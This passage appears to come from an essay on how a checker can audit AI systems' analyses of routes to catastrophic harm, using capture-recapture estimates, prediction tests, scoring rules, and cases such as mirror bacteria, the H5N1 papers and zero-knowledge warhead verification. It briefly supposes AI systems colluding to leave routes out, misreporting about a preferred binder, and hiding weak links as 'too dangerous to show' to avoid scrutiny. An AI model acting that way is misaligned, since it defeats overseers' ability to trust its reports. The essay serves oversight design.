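Ecologists use similar reasoning to count fish. They catch 20, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 15 and find that 10 have tags. Two-thirds of the second catch carried tags, so the 20 tagged fish are probably about two-thirds of the population, which makes 30 fish. This is the capture-recapture method, and a checker can apply it to two independent searches for routes to harm without planting anything. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ routes and have m in common, the estimated total is

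N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

With 20 routes in one list, 15 in the other and 10 in both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different routes, so about 5 remain unseen. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and the usual margin of error runs from no unseen routes to about 11.

The method depends on these assumptions. Both searches must look at the same method and the same kinds of harm. Every listed route must be real, since an invented one that appears in only one list raises the estimate. The checker must also recognise when two descriptions refer to the same route. If she fails to match 2 of the 10 routes that appear in both lists, m falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 37.5. The searches must be independent, and all routes must be about equally easy to find.

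Two AI systems will often fail the last condition, because developers train them on much the same text and some routes are missing from all of it. Suppose there are 40 routes, but 15 of them involve chemistry that neither system knows. Of the remaining 25, one system finds 20 and the other finds 15. If they search independently within those 25, they will have about 12 in common, and the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25. Their lists contain 23 different routes, so the checker concludes that about two are unseen, when the true number is 17.

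Shared training makes the estimate too low even for routes that both systems could find, because they tend to find the same easy ones. Collusion is worse, because a route that both systems agree to leave out appears in neither list and the formula can't reveal it. If they submit identical lists of 15 routes, the estimate is 15 × 15 ÷ 15 = 15, which implies that no routes are missing. That is the most reassuring result possible, even though the second search gave the checker no information.

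She can test for shared blind spots by planting the same 40 routes for both searches to find. If each search misses 10 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 2.5 routes on average (40 × 0.25 × 0.25). If both miss the same 8, their errors are closely related, and she should treat any estimate from them as a lower limit. A better second search would use a different kind of source, such as a team of chemists who have not seen the first list, or a model from another developer. Even then, both searches could miss the same route, just as two groups of chemists in 1984 could easily have agreed on every reaction and both left out the clouds.

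### Links the checker cannot understand

Sometimes a search finds a pathway, but the checker cannot follow one of its links. An expert often knows an answer through concepts that took years to learn, and trusts those concepts because they have worked before. Barnes and Christiano found that such an expert may be unable to write out an argument in which a layperson can verify every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that an argument that is short in a form an AI system can judge can be impossibly long when written out for a person to judge.

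The checker can still test the link's predictions. The pathway for Tolvite included the claim that a new binder keeps phosphorus usable by algae until summer. Suppose the system bases this claim on a pattern in the binder's molecular structure that chemists have no name for. The checker gives the system the structures of 20 other binders and asks which will still hold usable phosphorus in June. The system records its answers before a laboratory it does not control runs the test. If it gets 18 right, guessing is an unlikely explanation, because coin tosses would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts.

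Coin-flipping is a weak baseline, however. If a freshwater ecologist using an ordinary rule of thumb gets 17 right, the unnamed pattern adds very little. The checker should look at the cases where the system and the ecologist disagree. She also learns nothing about conditions outside the test, such as how the binder behaves in a fast stream, because all twenty tanks held still water at one temperature.

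Asking for probabilities makes the test more informative if the scoring is right. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98 percent chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99 percent will look better than one who says 98 percent in 98 cases out of 100. They therefore use a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes. One such rule gives each forecast the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The average scores are then

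- 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10 for the honest forecast
- 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.18 for the exaggerated one

The honest forecast does better because its score is closer to zero. The system gains nothing in the long run by overstating its confidence that a binder is harmless.

Accurate predictions show that the system knows something and that it reported what it knew in those cases. It could still be dishonest about the one binder it wants to use, so the last test should be on that binder, if the test is safe to run.

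Checks from outside the system are still rare in automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks from formal proofs at the top to a model's own opinion at the bottom, with programs that anyone can run and physical experiments in between. Of the 24 research systems it examined in detail, 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to repeat a run. The only system that clearly used an outside check within its own research loop predated language-model agents. Experiments also need scrutiny. The robotic laboratory A-Lab reported making dozens of new compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

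Some links in a pathway are dangerous to test. Measuring whether a gas dissolves in rain, or how fast two compounds react in a sealed flask, puts hardly anyone at risk. But letting something spread to find out whether it passes from person to person would cause the harm in question. Carro and colleagues' debates included mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Releasing such organisms to learn whether they would escape natural defences would be unsafe.

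The checker can often avoid the dangerous test by starting with the links that are easy and safe to test. If one of them is false, the dangerous link no longer matters. If they all hold, she can sometimes test the remaining link on a harmless relative of the substance, or in a computer model that has predicted similar cases correctly. If neither is possible, the sensible ruling is to restrict the method and mark that link "untested".

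## Can a pathway be audited without spreading dangerous knowledge?

The details that let a checker audit a pathway can also help an attacker cause the harm. When a system marks a link "untested", both learn which experiment is missing. A statement such as "Exposure may lead to adverse effects" is too vague to help either of them, but a pathway that names the substance, the dose and the point at which the body's defences fail gives both enough to start work. A sound pathway is also more dangerous to publish than an unsound one, because an attacker who follows it can cause the harm.

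### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard needs no details, because a capable person can work them out from the idea, or even from knowing that the thing is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already published. Attackers have many ways to do harm and don't know which are worth their time, so a defender who discusses her worst weaknesses helps them narrow their search.

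A hazard system would routinely create attention hazards. If it ruled on 10,000 methods and restricted 40, a list of those 40 would be valuable to an attacker, with or without pathways. Hiding information selectively can make this worse by drawing attention to what is hidden. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Similarly, a system that explained 39 of its restrictions would draw attention to the one it left unexplained.

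How dangerous a disclosure is depends on who might use it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that a few sophisticated attackers probably know the easy discoveries already, so publishing those adds little risk. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easy discovery may be worth withholding, since many of them would never make it alone. The paper also compares a dangerous project to a puzzle, where a piece is less hazardous the more of the others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most hazardous. This is a problem for a checker, because the link that was hardest to discover is often the one she most needs to examine.

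### Mirror bacteria

For one hazard, mirror bacteria, scientists have published the pathway before anyone could carry out the research. Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have everything reversed. None exists, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), judged that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. Some of the article's 38 authors had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal.

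Their pathway begins when someone builds a mirror bacterium and it leaves the laboratory. It grows on nutrients that have no handedness. It enters people, animals and plants. In animals, it gets in through the small breaches that ordinary bacteria cross all the time. Immune defences depend heavily on the shape of molecules and largely fail to respond, so the bacterium multiplies and may kill its host. Outside the body, the viruses and many of the predators that keep bacteria in check can't control it either, so it persists, spreads and infects again.

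Adamala and colleagues call the analysis "necessarily uncertain" and say only that they cannot rule out the worst case, lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Experiments show that mirror proteins don't reliably trigger antibodies and resist being cut up, a step immune cells need before they can respond fully. Extending these results from single proteins to a whole bacterium is an inference. The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* makes a stronger claim and calls it "plausible, even likely" that sufficiently robust mirror bacteria could spread unchecked.

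Experts checked the pathway privately for years before it was published, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who attended, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were there. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who was studying biological risks, grew worried and in February 2022 took his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked other experts, but they did not reassure him. By early 2024, a larger group was inviting specialists to prove the hypothesis wrong. The group then briefed governments and funders, and published the article with a 299-page report.

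The authors gave two reasons for publishing. The first was that silence would not prevent the harm. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* relates the report's warning that well-intentioned research would probably create mirror life eventually if nobody raised serious concerns. The second was timing. Building a mirror bacterium would still take many skilled people, years of work and a large budget, so the warning gave an attacker little he could use soon, while funders and scientists had time to keep those barriers high. Mark Davis, another author, told Stanford University (2024) that by thinking about it now "we can prevent that future completely". The general idea was already public. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. The authors mostly added attention and detail to the hazard, which still mattered.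 George Church, also an author, has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could start from what scientists have already published.

### Which links the critics disputed

Publication let outsiders dispute particular links, most of all the immune link. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who later joined the authors, at first thought that the body could make antibodies against any shape, mirrored or not. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps, where immune cells have to detect the invader. Other scientists told Ornes that certain sugars already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, some of them on disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system recognises both. Kamat (2025), in *Mirror Image Biology*, lists defences that don't depend on handedness and should still work, though perhaps more slowly. Nobody has measured whether a slower defence would be enough.

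Another objection, from slides for a National Academies workshop, is that a mirror bacterium would make a poor pathogen because the molecules bacteria use to attack a host would not fit the host's molecules. Adamala and colleagues argued in the original article that if the immune response fails badly enough, a bacterium doesn't need those molecules and only has to grow. So the objection matters mainly if the immune link is weaker than they think. Another doubt in the slides is whether mirror bacteria would easily gain a foothold against ordinary ones.

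Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University, disputes the first link and considers mirror organisms far beyond present-day science. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas ranks the danger at about "position 382 on my list", but also says that so much is unknown that the risk is very difficult to assess. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously challenged the hypothesis. The critics and Esvelt can both be right, because neither side has much evidence about a link that hasn't been tested.

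Meetings and official bodies have not settled these disputes. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) covers 26 presentations given over two days in September 2025 and records no consensus. Speakers said significant evidence was lacking, and one asked for a research agenda to narrow the gap between experts. They also discussed where research should stop. Ellington, despite his doubts, suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, might be a red line. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently.

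Several organisations have acted anyway. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation won't fund research that leads to one, and that a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General issued a brief on the risks in March 2026. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start early on treaties and legislation because they take a long time. As with the 1978 ban on CFC sprays, these restrictions come while the pathway is only partly tested. They also cost less than that ban did, because no industry depends on mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues recommend no new limits on most work with mirror molecules. These molecules would let scientists test parts of the immune link without building the organism.

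### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 research began after the experiments were finished. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his laboratory had made it contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka had reached a similar result by a different method. Both had submitted papers, and the US government, which had funded the work, consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

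In December 2011 the board asked the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Opponents of publication thought the scientists had created an unnecessary risk, and that the genetic sequences would make a dangerous strain much easier to produce. Supporters answered that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for. All of the mutations in Fouchier's virus had already appeared in wild strains, though never all in one strain, so a similar virus might already have been evolving in nature.

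Withholding the details required a way to share them with the people who needed them, and governments couldn't find one quickly. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would be better than publishing parts of them immediately. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and new information, including evidence about the virus's effects and the benefits for surveillance. It reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's, and both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

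The board's first proposal would have removed a data hazard but left the idea hazard, because the published conclusion would still have revealed that it could be done. By then the conference talk and months of headlines had added an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues warn in general that late attempts at secrecy draw attention to what they are meant to hide. The mirror bacteria group had at least ten years of lead time, unlike the flu researchers, who had none. An AI system that rules on a method before anyone has tried it is closer to the mirror bacteria group's situation, if someone reads the ruling in time.

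### Five ways to limit what people read

If the CFC pathway had been dangerous to publish, a government could have limited access to it in several ways. Each would have let a checker verify something different.

| Arrangement | What a checker could still verify | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads a summary: "spray-can gases will thin the ozone layer" | Whether ozone is falling, and whether that matters | A false link between the can and the ozone |
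| A few cleared reviewers read all seven links | Every link that their own fields cover | Whatever none of them knows, such as the cloud chemistry |
| Everyone reads the pathway with link 4, the chlorine cycle, removed | The other six links, and any loss of ozone that link 4 predicts | Whether the hidden mechanism is real |
| Seven reviewers read one link each | Each link by itself | Whether the links fit together |
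| Everyone receives a proof that the hidden figures exceed a limit | The arithmetic | Whether the figures are true |

Showing a pathway only to cleared reviewers preserves the most detail for an audit. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe that for some ideas, telling a single key researcher brings almost all the benefit of sharing and avoids most of the risk. Esvelt's approach to Relman is an example. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the reviewers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks, funded Esvelt's research, supported the technical report and now supports the charity that asked for the National Academies workshop. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, but if the group had kept its findings secret, outsiders would have had to take its word that the critics got a fair hearing.

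Removing a link from a pathway protects little if an expert can guess it from the links around it. It can also hide a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and they withheld the genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. According to Lewis and colleagues, this also limited who could work on the treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about the sequence, and they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

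Those researchers were apparently trying to be responsible, but a system rewarded for accepted justifications could learn to label its weakest link "too dangerous to show" to avoid scrutiny. The developer should so treat a hidden link as untested until somebody with access has tested it. A laboratory can sometimes test a link by checking its predictions, without knowing the mechanism, as it could for the unnamed pattern in Tolvite's binder.

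Dividing the links among reviewers prevents any one of them from seeing the whole pathway, but it can also hide problems. The danger of mirror bacteria went largely unexamined for years because nobody had all the relevant knowledge. Glass says that chemists didn't know how far biologists had come with synthetic cells, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. The hazard became visible only when people from several fields compared what they knew. Reviewers who had each read only one passage of the titanium dioxide opinion could likewise have missed its omission about clumping. If the links are divided, at least one cleared person therefore has to check how they connect.

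### A proof that reveals only the verdict

Cryptographers have a more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a claim is valid without sharing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace it to work by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Barak, Glaser and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapted it to arms control, where inspectors must become confident that a warhead is genuine while learning nothing about its design. Earlier proposals measured the warhead and hid the result behind an "information barrier", electronics that show only pass or fail. Either side might tamper with such a device, and the inspected country might fear that it leaks secrets.

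Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe a method that avoids recording the secret. It compares a test item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine, by passing neutrons through each onto an array of detectors.

1. The host secretly preloads two arrays with a "negative" of the reference item. Where the item lets many neutrons through, the detectors start with a low count, and where it lets few through, they start high.
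2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which item.
3. The neutrons add their counts. If an item matches the negative, every detector ends at about the same total, and the inspector sees a blank image.

Suppose the intended total is 5,000 and the reference item lets 1,800 neutrons through at one spot. The host preloads 3,200 there. A genuine item brings the count to about 5,000, with random variation of around 71 (the square root of 5,000). A fake that lets 2,300 through brings the count to about 5,500. The excess of 500 is about seven times the normal variation, so the inspector notices.

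The host could try to cheat by preloading one array to suit the fake. But he doesn't know where the inspector will put that array, and if it ends up behind the reference item, both images come out wrong. He has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵) over five. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* reports calculations in which the method readily distinguished items with material removed. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which Philippe and colleagues compared real objects this way.

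A harm pathway is much harder to verify this way. The warhead test checks whether an object matches a reference that everyone trusts. A laboratory could perhaps compare a new method with a secret list of known hazards similarly, but an unforeseen method would have no match on the list.

Cryptographers can also prove that someone did a hidden calculation correctly, which is closer to what a pathway needs. But they can't prove that the hidden inputs are accurate. In the titanium dioxide case, a valid proof could have shown that a secret mass and a secret density gave a loading below 60 percent, while concealing the density, the one number the companies needed to see. A proof about the listed routes also can't show that the list is complete. And the verdict reveals information too, since "this method can kill thousands of people" is an idea hazard even without further detail.

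A laboratory might settle for the equivalent of an information barrier, a sealed AI checker that reads the full pathway and outputs only "accept" or "reject". This would keep the details secret, but people would then have to trust the checker, which may be open to persuasion or miss the same errors as the first system.

### Who pays for secrecy

Mistakes last longer when few people are allowed to read the evidence. If, for illustration, each qualified reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular error, five independent readers have about a 23 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.95⁵), and a hundred have a chance above 99 percent. Lewis and colleagues' article, for example, reports 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1 and gives the fatality rate as 58 percent, when it should be 53 percent. The error doesn't affect their argument, but any reader can correct it because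 the article includes both numbers.

Reviewers rarely suffer from their own errors. If they wrongly restrict a project and keep their reasons secret, the researcher loses the work and can't contest those reasons, whereas the pigment manufacturers could read the committee's opinion and challenge it in court. Secrecy also makes the people endangered by a wrong clearance even less likely to hear about it. But there can be good reason to keep a clearance secret, because a document that explains why twenty routes to harm are blocked also lists twenty obstacles that someone could try to remove.

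A laboratory can usually keep a pathway secret and still safely publish how many reviewers read it, which fields they came from, who chose them, how many links they tested and how they voted. Outsiders could tell from the advisory board's 12-to-6 vote on Fouchier's paper that it was a closer call than Kawaoka's, and the vote revealed none of the mutations. The laboratory can also set a date to review the secrecy again, since a hidden detail may become harmless once it is common knowledge, or more dangerous as equipment gets cheaper. Outsiders still can't check the pathway themselves, but they can see how much checking they are being asked to take on trust.
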